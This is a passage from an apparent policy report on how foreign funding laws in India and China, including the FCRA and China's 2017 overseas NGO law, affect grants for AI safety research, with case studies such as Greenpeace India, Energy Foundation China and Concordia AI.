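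The government introduced the bill in March 2026 and sent it to a joint parliamentary committee in August. On 6 December the law minister said the lower house would debate it after the committee reported (The New Indian Express, *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report*, 2026). Most of the argument has been about religion. Nair (2026), in *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, reports that Christian groups want the bill withdrawn, while organisations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist movement from which the BJP grew, want it strengthened. The law would also apply to research institutes, which the main groups on either side are hardly considering.

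### Kudankulam

The closest Indian parallel to AI safety advocacy is the movement against the Kudankulam nuclear power station in Tamil Nadu. The Indian government was building it with Russian reactors, as part of a technology programme it regarded as a matter of national pride. Opponents said that an accident could be catastrophic and that officials were hiding the risks. Protests had gone on since the 1980s, but they grew much larger in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan and as the first reactor neared completion. The 2004 tsunami had hit this coast, so people in its fishing villages understood the danger a wave posed to a reactor without foreigners explaining it.

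In February 2012 the prime minister, Manmohan Singh of Congress, told the journal *Science* that American-funded groups were causing the nuclear programme's difficulties. His government deported a German visitor it accused of helping the protesters, and froze the bank accounts of several local charities, including church bodies. S. P. Udayakumar, who led the movement, denied taking foreign money and threatened to sue. The government never publicly proved that foreign donors had paid for the protests. Police meanwhile filed sedition cases against thousands of villagers.

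The protests did delay work for some months, so officials' complaints had a basis. But the first reactor had been due in 2007 and was already years late when these protests began. The Supreme Court allowed the plant to open in 2013.

### The Intelligence Bureau's growth figure

In June 2014, a few weeks after the BJP's Narendra Modi became prime minister, newspapers obtained a report that the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic security service, had written for his office. It accused foreign-funded groups of organising opposition to nuclear plants, coal power, genetically modified crops, mines and dams in order to hold India back. It singled out Greenpeace as a threat to national economic security and put the damage at 2 to 3 per cent of GDP growth a year.

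The bureau showed no calculation for this figure, and it is hard to think of one that would support it. The official growth rate at the time was 4.7 per cent, so the claim implied that activists were destroying roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the growth India would otherwise have had. A loss of 2 to 3 per cent of GDP was about $40 billion to $55 billion a year. One of the largest projects on the bureau's list was a $12 billion steelworks planned by the South Korean company POSCO, or $1.2 billion a year if spent evenly over ten years. To cause the claimed loss, activists would have had to block more than thirty projects of that size at once, with foreign money as the decisive cause each time.

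This check is crude, because an economy can lose more from a missing power station than the station would have cost to build. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey* for 2014–15 offers a better one. It put the total value of all stalled projects, held up for any reason and accumulated over years, at about 7 per cent of one year's GDP. For private projects, which made up most of the total, it blamed over-optimistic investment and too much borrowing more than missing permits. Some foreign-funded campaigns certainly delayed some projects, but the Intelligence Bureau's number had no visible basis.

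The Indian Express also found that part of the report closely matched a speech Modi had given in 2006 about a conspiracy of foreign-funded activists, so the analysts may have been telling the new prime minister what he already believed.

AI safety advocates are more exposed to this accusation than the anti-nuclear movement was. Greenpeace always denied that it wanted India to grow more slowly, whereas some AI safety groups openly ask for slower AI development. Some American politicians already claim that foreign money drives opposition to data centres. An Indian official estimating the economic cost of an AI pause could produce a far larger figure than the Intelligence Bureau did, and it would be just as hard to check.

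### Greenpeace India in court

The home ministry began by blocking transfers to Greenpeace India from its parent body, Greenpeace International, and from an American climate foundation. In January 2015 the Delhi High Court ordered the ministry to release the money, because the government had produced nothing to justify holding it. The same month, officials took the campaigner Priya Pillai off a flight to London, where she was going to tell British MPs about a planned coal mine at Mahan in central India. The court ruled in March that this had violated her rights, and that citizens may disagree with the government's idea of development.

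In April the ministry suspended the group's registration and froze its bank accounts, including those that held Indian donations. Most of Greenpeace India's income came from Indian supporters, so the freeze threatened to close it within weeks. In May the Delhi court let it use its Indian donations again. In September the ministry cancelled the registration. The Madras High Court suspended that order, and later suspended an attempt by Tamil Nadu's registrar to dissolve the group as a legal entity. In 2018 the agency that investigates financial crime froze its accounts again. Early the next year Greenpeace India closed two offices and let many of its staff go.

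Russia ignored the Strasbourg judgment in favour of Ecodefense, whereas the Indian government generally obeyed its courts and then used another legal power. Greenpeace India won most of its hearings and survives on Indian donations. The rulings preserved its right to speak but didn't give it a dependable way to receive foreign grants. The first freeze would probably have closed a small research group without lawyers or thousands of local donors.

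### Research bodies that lost their permits

Research institutes, like protest groups, can lose permission to receive foreign money, even if they have close ties to the government. The government helped to found and finance the Public Health Foundation of India, a private institute, in 2006. The foundation trained health workers and advised ministries. In April 2017 the home ministry cancelled the registration that allowed it to receive foreign money. Among other breaches, the ministry accused it of using such money to lobby MPs, journalists and officials for tobacco control.

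Tobacco control was government policy, and India had signed the international treaty on it. The foundation therefore lost its registration partly for advocating something the health ministry wanted. It denied wrongdoing and later regained its registration. Its official connections may have helped with that, but they hadn't prevented the cancellation.

The Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in Delhi founded in 1973, fared worse. Tax officials searched its offices in September 2022. The home ministry suspended its registration in February 2023 and cancelled it in January 2024. Roughly three-quarters of its funding had come from abroad, and most of its staff left. The tax authorities also accused it of involvement in a movement against coal mining in the Hasdeo forest, where one of its programmes had helped villagers use environmental law.

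The centre says the home ministry justified the cancellation partly on the ground that policy reports on the centre's website counted as current affairs. Think tanks routinely publish such reports. If that reading stands, an AI governance institute would break the law by posting an analysis of a bill while Parliament was debating it, when the analysis would be most useful. The 2026 form, with its list of publications and its reminder about news, will make cases like this easier to bring. ICNL thinks groups may still publish research but should avoid political commentary. On that view, a paper on how to test AI models for deception would be much safer to publish than one on who should be liable when models deceive.

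In both cases the ministry also alleged ordinary breaches of the accounting rules, and some of those allegations may have been true. The FCRA has so many requirements that a busy institute can easily break one. Officials who dislike a group's opinions therefore rarely need to give that as their reason for acting against it.

### The Gates Foundation and vaccine advice

The Gates Foundation, an American foundation, was a major donor to the Public Health Foundation. It has also paid for research through the Indian state. Since 2012 it and the government's Department of Biotechnology have jointly run and funded Grand Challenges India, a programme of research competitions on subjects such as sanitation, nutrition and child health. The Biotechnology Industry Research Assistance Council, a non-profit company that the department owns, manages the programme and pays the winners.

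This partnership survived the change of government in 2014 and the actions against Greenpeace and the Public Health Foundation. Indian officials help choose the subjects and the winners, so they would be attacking their own programme if they called it foreign interference. But the foundation gave up a good deal of control, since it could not use the programme to support research that the department didn't want.

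Official partnership did not always protect the foundation. It also paid for a unit at the Public Health Foundation that served as the secretariat of the national advisory group on immunisation. The group advises the health ministry on which vaccines to give to tens of millions of children. The Swadeshi Jagran Manch, an economic nationalist group linked to the RSS, complained that the foundation had ties to vaccine makers. In February 2017 the health ministry said it would take over and fund the secretariat. A senior official explained that outside funding had created a perception of influence. Nobody had shown that the foundation had improperly changed any advice, and its other work with the ministry continued.

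An earlier project had contributed to this distrust. In 2009 the American non-profit PATH, using Gates Foundation money, began giving the vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, to thousands of girls in two Indian states. Seven of the girls died. Government investigators found that the vaccine was very unlikely to have caused the deaths, but that there were serious faults in how the project had obtained consent. The government halted the project in 2010, and a parliamentary committee condemned PATH in 2013. India went more than a decade without adding the vaccine to its national programme. Cost and supply contributed to the delay, and backlash against the project plausibly did too.

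The Indian government accepted Gates money for laboratory research but became uneasy when the money paid for advice on national policy. The AI equivalent would be accepting a foreign grant for research on testing methods but refusing one that paid the staff of a committee on AI regulation. Donors who care mostly about policy may be more tempted by the second kind of grant.

### Who could take an AI safety grant

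The law leaves several routes open.

| Recipient | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A state university or institute, such as an IIT | Exemption from the FCRA | The institution's own approval process, and official influence over it |
| An established non-profit or private university | Registration for a listed purpose | Renewal, and the rule against current affairs |
| A new non-profit | Prior permission for one donor and project | Delay, and inspections between instalments |
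| A company or consultant | A genuine contract for services | Officials may decide that the contract is really a grant |

State institutions have the clearest legal position. IIT Delhi (2022) certifies that it is exempt from every provision of the act, because Parliament created it and government auditors check its accounts. The Leaflet, a legal news site, cautioned that the government had not clarified whether the 2020 amendments apply to exempt bodies. The certificate dates from two years after the amendments, so the institute evidently believes it is still exempt. A cautious donor would still ask for the ministry's view in writing.

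The ban on transfers affects AI safety more than most fields because AI safety relies heavily on small grants. A typical programme gives a few thousand dollars each to dozens of students and independent researchers, chosen by someone who knows the local scene. An Indian non-profit can't do this with foreign money. It could hire the researchers or commission work from them for its own project, but it would then have to manage them. A foreign funder could pay each of them directly, but would need separate legal advice on whether each payment counted as a foreign contribution. Fellowships held in London or Berkeley avoid this problem, but require the researchers to leave India.

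Routing the money through an exempt state body might help, as it did for the Gates Foundation. However, the FCRA treats money as foreign however many organisations it passes through, so private final recipients could still need permission. Other state institutes would be easier to pay.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. A small hub under the IT ministry coordinates work at universities and other partner institutions, which apply to take part, whereas Britain built a large central laboratory. The ministry's first research projects dealt with bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, auditing and "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). A later round added deepfake detection and security testing. Most of this work concerns present harms. Some of it, such as unlearning, is also useful against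 catastrophic misuse, but loss of control over AI has not been a priority.

The money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). The original plan allocated 205 million rupees (about $2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total, to "safe and trusted AI". Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was more than sixty times the amount for safety.

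A foreign donor could therefore double India's planned public spending on AI safety with a small part of its own budget. Soros's money was similarly large relative to the state's in Russia in the early 1990s. But Russia could not pay its scientists, whereas India has chosen to spend its AI budget on computing power and start-ups. Indian officials are unlikely to defend a foreign donor as Saltykov did, because they could replace the money at any time.

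It is unclear whether any foreign philanthropist has yet made an AI safety grant to an Indian institution. Exempt institutes don't file FCRA returns, so the ministry's database could miss such a grant. The best-known foreign contribution to a neighbouring field is the $1 million Google gave to the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which studies fairness, explainability and safety. The government did not treat the centre as suspect, and in 2025 it chose the centre's head, Balaraman Ravindran, to chair the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. But Google is also one of the largest foreign investors in India, and a foundation with no investments there could not count on the same treatment.

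## China: how the 2017 law sorts foreign non-profits

China requires a foreign foundation to go through the police, directly or through a Chinese partner, before it pays for anything there, whereas India's home ministry decides which local groups may receive money from abroad. The Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organisations, in force since 1 January 2017, covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, so a foundation based in Hong Kong counts as foreign.

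### A law drafted by the police

Before 2017, most foreign non-profits in China had no clear legal status. A 2004 regulation let foreign foundations register with the civil affairs ministry, which also registers Chinese charities, but only a few dozen did. Others set up companies or ran projects through Chinese partners.

The new law gave the job to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry was also the law's main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, a legislative record. The legislature's standing committee passed the law in April 2016 by 147 votes to 1, with one abstention. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*, a guide from an American online magazine, dates the Communist Party's public calls for such regulation to 2013. It links the law to a series of security laws from 2014 to 2016, including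 one on counter-terrorism, and concludes that the government sees foreign non-profits more as a security issue than as a civil society issue.

The state magazine Beijing Review defended the law in *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law*, arguing that many countries regulate foreign non-profits and that clear rules would help these groups develop. The law gave some groups a legal status they had lacked, which let them open bank accounts. But it also lets police who suspect a breach question staff, enter offices, copy documents, close premises and inspect bank accounts.

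### How a foundation could fund a workshop

Suppose an American foundation wants to pay for a three-day workshop at a public university in Beijing on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The rules below come from an English translation of the law, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau, 2018).

The foundation would first check that the subject is allowed. Foreign non-profits may work in the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport, environmental protection, and poverty and disaster relief. They may not engage in or finance "political activities", which the law doesn't define. A workshop on testing methods would count as science or education, but the university might well ask the foundation to drop any session on how China should regulate its AI companies.

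The foundation would then ask whether this law applies to it. Foreign universities, hospitals, academic organisations and research institutes in natural science or engineering follow separate state rules when they work with Chinese counterparts. If an American university organised the workshop, it could probably use those rules. A foundation can't, and quietly funding the university's workshop would be risky because the law forbids "covertly" financing activities in China. An AI safety laboratory set up as a non-profit might argue that it is an engineering research institute, but Chinese officials would decide whether to accept that.

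If the law applies, the foundation has two lawful routes. The first is to register a representative office. The foundation must have operated abroad for more than two years, which would rule out many new AI safety donors. It must also find a supervisory unit in its field that agrees to sponsor it. Once the unit agrees, the foundation has 30 days to apply to the police, with proof of its premises, the source of its funds and that its proposed head has no criminal record. The police then have 60 days to decide.

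Finding a willing supervisory unit is usually the hard part. The unit has to guide the foreign group, comment on its reports and help the police investigate it. Its staff can face prosecution if they neglect these duties. A ministry official who sponsors an unfamiliar AI foundation therefore takes on work and risk for little reward. The law provides no appeal if every possible sponsor declines.

Every December, an office must also submit a plan for the next year's projects and spending, which the supervisory unit must approve. After each year, the office files a report with accounts that a Chinese firm has audited. It may not raise money or recruit members in China.

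For a single workshop, the foundation would choose the second route, a temporary activity. This route requires a Chinese partner, which must be a state body, a "people's organisation" (an official mass organisation, such as the women's federation), a public institution or a registered social organisation. A public university qualifies, but a private company doesn't, so the foundation couldn't partner with a Chinese AI developer.

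The university first obtains its internal and official approvals. At least 15 days before the workshop, it files these with the police, along with proof that the foundation legally exists, their written agreement, the workshop's purpose, dates and place, and details of the budget and bank account. An activity can last up to a year, after which the partners must file again.

This is formally a filing, so it doesn't need police approval. But if the police think the workshop threatens national security or the national interest, or is political, they must tell the university to stop it at once.

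All the money has to go through the university's bank account and be recorded separately. The foundation couldn't directly send a speaker's fee from California or repay a student's train fare. Within 30 days of the workshop, the partners report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

### Paying outside the two routes

A foreign non-profit that has neither registered an office nor filed an activity may not finance any person or organisation to carry out activities in mainland China on its behalf. Chinese people and organisations may not accept such money either. An American programme that sent a few thousand dollars to an independent AI safety researcher in Shanghai would seriously risk breaking this rule, though "activities" is vague enough that a donor could dispute whether it covers some grants.

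The police can ban the work, confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. The same penalties apply to Chinese recipients who knowingly take part. The maximum detention rises to 15 days for offences such as funding political activities, illegally obtaining state secrets or spreading information that harms the national interest, if the act is not also a crime. A group that loses its registration, or that the police stop from carrying out an activity, can't return for five years. The ministry can put the worst offenders on an "unwelcome list" and bar them permanently.

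These detentions are short compared with the five years in prison that India's law allows. However, the Chinese law leaves serious offences to the criminal courts, where convictions for subversion or for passing on state secrets can bring very long sentences. The secrecy rules would pose a greater risk to a workshop on dangerous AI abilities than to most scientific meetings. If a Chinese participant described unpublished tests of a model that the military also used, both that person and the foreign organisers could be in legal trouble.

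### The offices that registered

| Date | Representative offices |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 305 |
| End of 2018 | 441 |
| End of 2019 | 524 |
| June 2022 | 608 |
| March 2026 | 728 |

The first three figures are from Li's *Registered overseas NGOs increase on mainland* (2020). Batke, an editor at ChinaFile, counted the offices still registered in June 2022. The latest total is from *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

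Growth slowed sharply after the first two years. ChinaFile's *A Look Back at Foreign NGOs in China in 2020* (2021) records a drop in new offices and temporary activities in 2020, but could not separate the effects of the pandemic from those of worse foreign relations and tighter political control. Registrations have since recovered somewhat. The legal publisher Conventus Law reported clearly more registrations in 2024 than in either of the previous two years, and Morgan Lewis counts 62 new offices in 2025, the most in five years.

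For a donor, most of this growth is weak evidence of how China would treat an AI safety group. ChinaFile's *Six Months In* (2017) found that trade groups dominated the early registrations and that few offices worked in politically sensitive fields. ChinaFile's *Two Years of Foreign NGO Law* (2019) found much the same mix, although foreign groups were filing many more temporary activities. The well-known names that Conventus Law picks out from 2024 are two accountancy bodies, ACCA and CPA Australia, and the American Heart Association.

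American groups can open offices under the law. When there were 631 offices in total, groups from the United States, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Britain ran 62 per cent of them, according to China Development Brief, a publication on Chinese civil society. By then the police had also recorded 4,018 temporary activities.

Chinese officials and newspapers used to put the number of foreign non-profits in the country at about 7,000, but nobody had a register before 2017. Many of the 7,000 ran only occasional projects, and some of those have presumably continued as temporary activities, so we can't conclude that the law drove out more than nine-tenths of the groups. The official figures also leave out groups that never looked for a supervisory unit or couldn't find one, so they don't show how often the state turns applicants away.

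The national law has hardly changed. NPC Observer lists only one amendment, in November 2017, and it concerned accounting staff. Local practice has changed more. Morgan Lewis reports that recent policy in Pudong and Lin-gang, two parts of Shanghai, puts more weight on services for foreign non-profits and less on security, though the national law still applies there. Of the 62 offices that opened in 2025, 15 were in Shanghai. Officials also pay particular attention to transfers of sensitive personal information and "important data" out of the country. An AI safety project that sent test results or user conversations to California could be subject to the data rules even if it was properly registered.

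### Who adapted and who closed

In *Not All NGOs Are Treated Equally* (2022), the political scientist Elizabeth Plantan compared how China applied its law with how Russia applied its foreign agent law, drawing partly on interviews with people in civil society. She argues that both governments weigh what a group can do for them, such as providing services or expertise, against the threat they think it poses. Groups with similar foreign ties can therefore be treated very differently under the same law.

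Her argument fits the registration figures, but it is hard to disprove, because an observer can usually find some benefit in a group that survived and some threat in one that didn't. Unlike Russia, which labelled groups that were already operating, China mostly selects groups at the start, when a ministry agrees or declines to sponsor them. Quiet refusals leave no public record, so researchers can't count them.

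Heike Holbig and Bertram Lang, who study Chinese politics, used registration data in *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society* (2022). They treat the law as a way to steer foreign groups towards work the party-state wants, as well as to exclude those it distrusts. If they are right, a group that is allowed to open an office may already have given up the work that would have led to a refusal.

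The Ford Foundation, an American grantmaker that had paid for legal aid and legal reform in China for decades, registered an office in 2017. It has since focused more on Chinese philanthropy and China's role in developing countries. ClientEarth, a British charity best known for suing governments and companies over pollution, also opened a Beijing office, where it trains Chinese judges and prosecutors to handle environmental cases. Both kept real influence over subjects they care about, but neither could use its Beijing office to oppose the state.

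Rights groups had fewer ways to adapt. The American Bar Association's rule-of-law programme closed its Beijing office at the end of 2016, just before the law took effect. In 2019 the police publicly accused Asia Catalyst, a New York group that trained Chinese health-rights organisations, of working without registering or filing.

Some of the best-known closures happened before the legislature passed the law in April 2016. That January, the police detained Peter Dahlin, a Swede whose group trained and funded Chinese rights lawyers, and deported him after a televised confession. A few weeks later, a leading women's legal aid centre in Beijing that had received Ford Foundation money closed under official pressure. The state was already shutting down foreign-funded rights work by other means, and the law made the division between welcome and unwelcome groups more permanent.

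### Energy Foundation China

Climate work is one of the fields where foreign money has lasted longest in China. The Energy Foundation, a San Francisco charity, has funded more than 4,000 projects there since 1999, according to Energy Foundation China's *Introduction*. It was part of the same organisation as the United States Energy Foundation until 2019. It focuses on China and now also calls itself Energy Foundation China.

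Energy Foundation China is about as reassuring to Chinese officials as a foreign charity could be. It has a representative office in Beijing, registered with the city's police. Its supervisory unit is the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful ministry in charge of economic planning. Its chief executive, Zou Ji, used to help run a climate research centre under the same ministry.

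Critics in Washington have used the same facts against Energy Foundation China. In January 2024 the Republican chairs of three House committees demanded documents about its American grants, according to the House Science Committee's announcement, *Chairs of Energy and Commerce, Science, and Natural Resources Committees Open Investigation*. They pointed out that China dominates the supply of batteries and solar panels and would gain if Americans used more of them. State Armor, an American group that campaigns against Chinese influence, gave critics more material in its 2025 report *Who Is Energy Foundation China?* When Senator Ted Cruz made similar charges at a hearing in June 2025, two Democratic senators dismissed them as a baseless conspiracy theory, Broadband Breakfast reported.

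The fullest version is a December 2025 letter from the Montana Department of Justice (2025), in which 26 Republican state attorneys general asked the federal government to investigate the foundation under FARA. They argue that it is an agent of the Chinese state because a ministry supervises it, former officials run it, and it has signed cooperation agreements with Chinese government bodies. They add that its San Francisco headquarters is a desk in a shared office, while 80 or 90 people work in Beijing. In their view, the American charity is a branch of its own Chinese office, which spends money to change American energy policy.

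Energy Foundation China's *FAQ* replies that the foundation takes no money from any government or party and that none directs its grants. It denies that the foundation funds or engages in activism, litigation or lobbying in any country. It also says that the foundation's American grants concern climate change in China, and that obeying China's rules for foreign non-profits is a legal duty that doesn't imply political alignment.

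The foundation is right that every foreign non-profit with an office in China has to register with the police and have an official supervisor, which the attorneys general don't mention. Having a supervisor therefore isn't enough to show that a non-profit is a Chinese front, since the American Heart Association has one too. But the foundation's reply is too sweeping, because the supervisor must also approve each year's projects and spending in China, which gives the ministry a veto over the Beijing office's work. The ministry has no legal power over grants made in the United States, though staff in Beijing who depend on its approval might hesitate to make a grant it would dislike.

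The foundation's funding also supports the accusation less than the attorneys general suggest. They identify no payment to it from the Chinese state. In a second letter, from the Montana Department of Justice (2026), state officials say the foundation received $88 million from European foundations over the past decade, including $70 million from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity. They call that charity an ally of the Communist Party, partly because its chief executive sits on a Chinese environmental advisory council and received a Chinese government award. These ties are real, but they fall well short of showing that Beijing controls the charity's spending.

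Most of the foundation's spending stays in China. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Climate Group Led by CCP Insiders Gave More Than $1M*, an article in a conservative outlet hostile to the foundation, counts $218 million in China since 2020 and about $15 million in the United States, or 6 per cent of the total. The attorneys general write that the foundation made over $156 million in grants in 2023, which would be about two-thirds of the Free Beacon's total for several years. The American grants they itemise for 2023 come to about $2.1 million. The attorneys general may have mistakenly used the accounts of the separate United States Energy Foundation.

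Most of their evidence on lawsuits predates the 2019 separation, including a $150,000 grant in 2011 to a lawyer who sued over global warming, and money for reports and journalism about oil companies in 2015 and 2016. The China-focused body kept the original tax number, so it is legally the same charity, but the American programme that made those grants now belongs to someone else.

Some recent evidence is harder to dismiss. The attorneys general cite tax forms on which the foundation reported lobbying, without giving an amount, and a 2025 California lobbying report listing $200,000 in payments to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. If they have matched those filings to the right organisation, the foundation needs to explain its flat denial of lobbying. The foundation also supported a trip to China by six American mayors in 2023, and in 2024 it gave $233,750 to a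 forum for state legislative leaders. Such contacts are normal in climate diplomacy, but mayors and state legislators make American policy, so it is a stretch to call the contacts unrelated to that policy.

The public record shows a charity with close ties to the Chinese state, a small American grants programme and some contact with American officials. It doesn't show that Beijing ordered any of the American work. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists two letters in which members of Congress name the foundation and ask for investigations, but neither letter reports findings. Four Republicans signed the later one in August, asking for a review of whether the foundation and other intermediaries had acted as unregistered Chinese agents (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2026).

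The foundation in the workshop example would avoid some of these problems because it would have no Beijing office or supervising ministry. But Chinese law would still require it to sign a written agreement with a state university before the university could take its money. The attorneys general count agreements with Chinese public bodies as evidence of agency, and Scott's letter describes Tsinghua, one of the most likely hosts for an AI workshop in Beijing, as committed to military uses of AI.

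## China: how AI safety work is organised and paid for

Most Chinese AI safety research takes place in state laboratories, universities and companies, which have their own funding. The field appears to have grown quickly with that money. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted 57 papers on the safety of frontier (the most advanced) AI in April 2026, up about 58 per cent from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two single months are weak evidence of a trend, however, because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines. Chinese AI research as a whole presumably grew too.

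### Who pays

It is easier to work out where the money comes from than how much there is.

| Organisation | Who pays | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly the state, especially the city of Shanghai | The share that goes to safety |
| University groups | Universities and state research grants | How much companies add |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry | Mainly the state | Whether companies pay to have their models tested |
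| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | City authorities supported its launch | Its budget and any other funders |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Probably its members | Whether it has a budget of its own |
| Company safety teams | The companies | Budgets and staff numbers |
| Concordia AI | Probably clients, and perhaps donors | Who they are and what they pay |

Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. It also builds its own models, so its safety researchers can study a model's training as well as its answers.

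University scientists in China rely heavily on the National Natural Science Foundation, a state funder. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) reports that one of the foundation's 2026 calls offered fairly modest sums per project for using AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, so a safety researcher would have to seek funding elsewhere. Concordia AI's 2024 report on the field noted that Chinese experts had begun to discuss minimum funding levels for AI safety research, which suggests that they thought existing levels were too low.

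CAICT tests other organisations' models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reported in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT had invited Chinese companies to register for that year's safety evaluations. An earlier issue, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, describes a check on three safety benchmarks run by Chinese organisations, which found that only CAICT's seemed to get regular updates. Steady funding from the state may be part of the reason, because donors and universities more readily pay to create a benchmark than to maintain one.

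The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. Leading Chinese institutions launched the association in early 2025 at an AI summit in France (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other governments had set up. That July, the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). The association probably costs little to run, because its members do the research and it mainly gives foreigners someone to talk to.

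Companies have recently begun to give safety teams more standing. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put a new AI data and safety department on the same level as its main product divisions, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October its research laboratory, Seed, announced a department for "Model-Alignment & Preparedness", which will work on making models follow human intentions and on the safety of AI agents. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) calls it the first such department at a frontier AI laboratory in China. A team like this needs no donor, but ByteDance can shrink it or keep its findings secret.

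### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the best-known Chinese organisation working on severe AI risks that is not part of a ministry, university or developer. Brian Tse founded it and runs it from offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Concordia AI publishes a newsletter and an annual report, and runs a platform that independently tests frontier models. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that in the platform's results for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated.

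The profile describes Concordia AI as a "social enterprise". The term usually means an organisation that pursues a public purpose and earns at least some of its income by selling services, but it does not indicate who the customers are. Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, and many register as companies. If Concordia AI did so, it could not be a foreign foundation's partner under the 2017 law, because private companies do not qualify. An office in Singapore could accept a foreign grant more easily, but the 2017 law would still apply if a foreign non-profit used that office to pay for activities on the mainland.

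Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety, including the paper counts above, comes from Concordia AI, so its income matters more than its size suggests. Foreign donors would want to know if it relied on money from Chinese developers whose models it tests, and Chinese officials would want to know if it relied on foreign donors. Publishing its main sources of income would help answer both questions, though naming a foreign donor could expose Concordia to attack.

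### Little money for independents

According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money". In his view, a lack of philanthropy and full-time posts keeps people from making a career of independent safety research, and the rules for non-profits favour established institutions. Commercial safety firms can survive, but only on work that customers will pay for. Chinese rules require developers to test some models before release, which creates a market for checking whether a chatbot produces banned content, but developers have less reason to pay for studies of whether future models might escape human control.

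China has rich donors. Chinese charities received gifts worth 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023, according to an estimate from Tsinghua University and Yishan Data cited by EconoTimes. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion), slightly more than the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates for AI safety giving worldwide in 2026. Nobody has worked out how much of the Chinese research money went to AI safety, but moving one per cent of it there would provide about $20 million a year.

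Companies gave more than three-quarters of charitable donations in China in 2023. They depend on official goodwill, so they have good reason to give to causes the government supports. Since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A Chinese donor could probably fund technical safety research without trouble, but funding a group that criticised the government's AI policy would be riskier.

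### What foreign donors have paid for

The foreign grants that are easiest to document paid people outside China to study it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET studies Chinese AI and publishes English translations of Chinese policy documents. Its researchers recommended export controls on chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the US government imposed broad controls on sales of that equipment and advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could accurately say that the largest AI safety donor had paid for part of the research arguing for those controls.

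Fellowships have supported smaller studies. The Centre for the Governance of AI, another grantee of Coefficient, hosted the researcher who wrote *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a study of Chinese media coverage. Years earlier, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, oversaw funding for one person to work full-time on helping Western organisations understand China. Donors have also paid for translation. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy advertised for bilingual people to translate online material on AI safety and related subjects, according to *Translation*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

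Coefficient may be planning more China-related grants. In May 2026 it was looking for grantmakers with a background in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

It is unclear whether Coefficient or any other foreign donor has directly funded AI safety research at a mainland institution. Coefficient's public grants database names the direct recipient, so if an American university spent part of a grant on a project with Tsinghua, a search for Chinese recipients would miss it. A second source is the Chinese police's public list of temporary activities by foreign non-profits, which names each non-profit and its Chinese partner. Neither source would show a consulting fee that a foreign company paid to a Chinese one.

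### Whether donors should wait

Todd (March 2018) argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that foreign enthusiasts could do lasting damage by promoting their ideas in China too early. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and several large AI safety donors have close ties to it.

Todd's main worry was "lock-in", because websites and articles stay online for years and people seldom revise their first impression. He said many people in Britain and America still associated his own charity with taking a well-paid job and donating the salary, even though it had repeatedly said this was usually not the best option. In China, a bad start could also lead to censorship.

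Some of Todd's examples were about translation. An early Chinese translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could be taken for a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was very similar to the title of a computer game. Todd wanted foreigners to start with private conversations, find a few Chinese people with relevant expertise and build a community of around 100 before anyone wrote public material. That community would then develop its own version of the ideas, perhaps starting from the ancient philosopher Mozi instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

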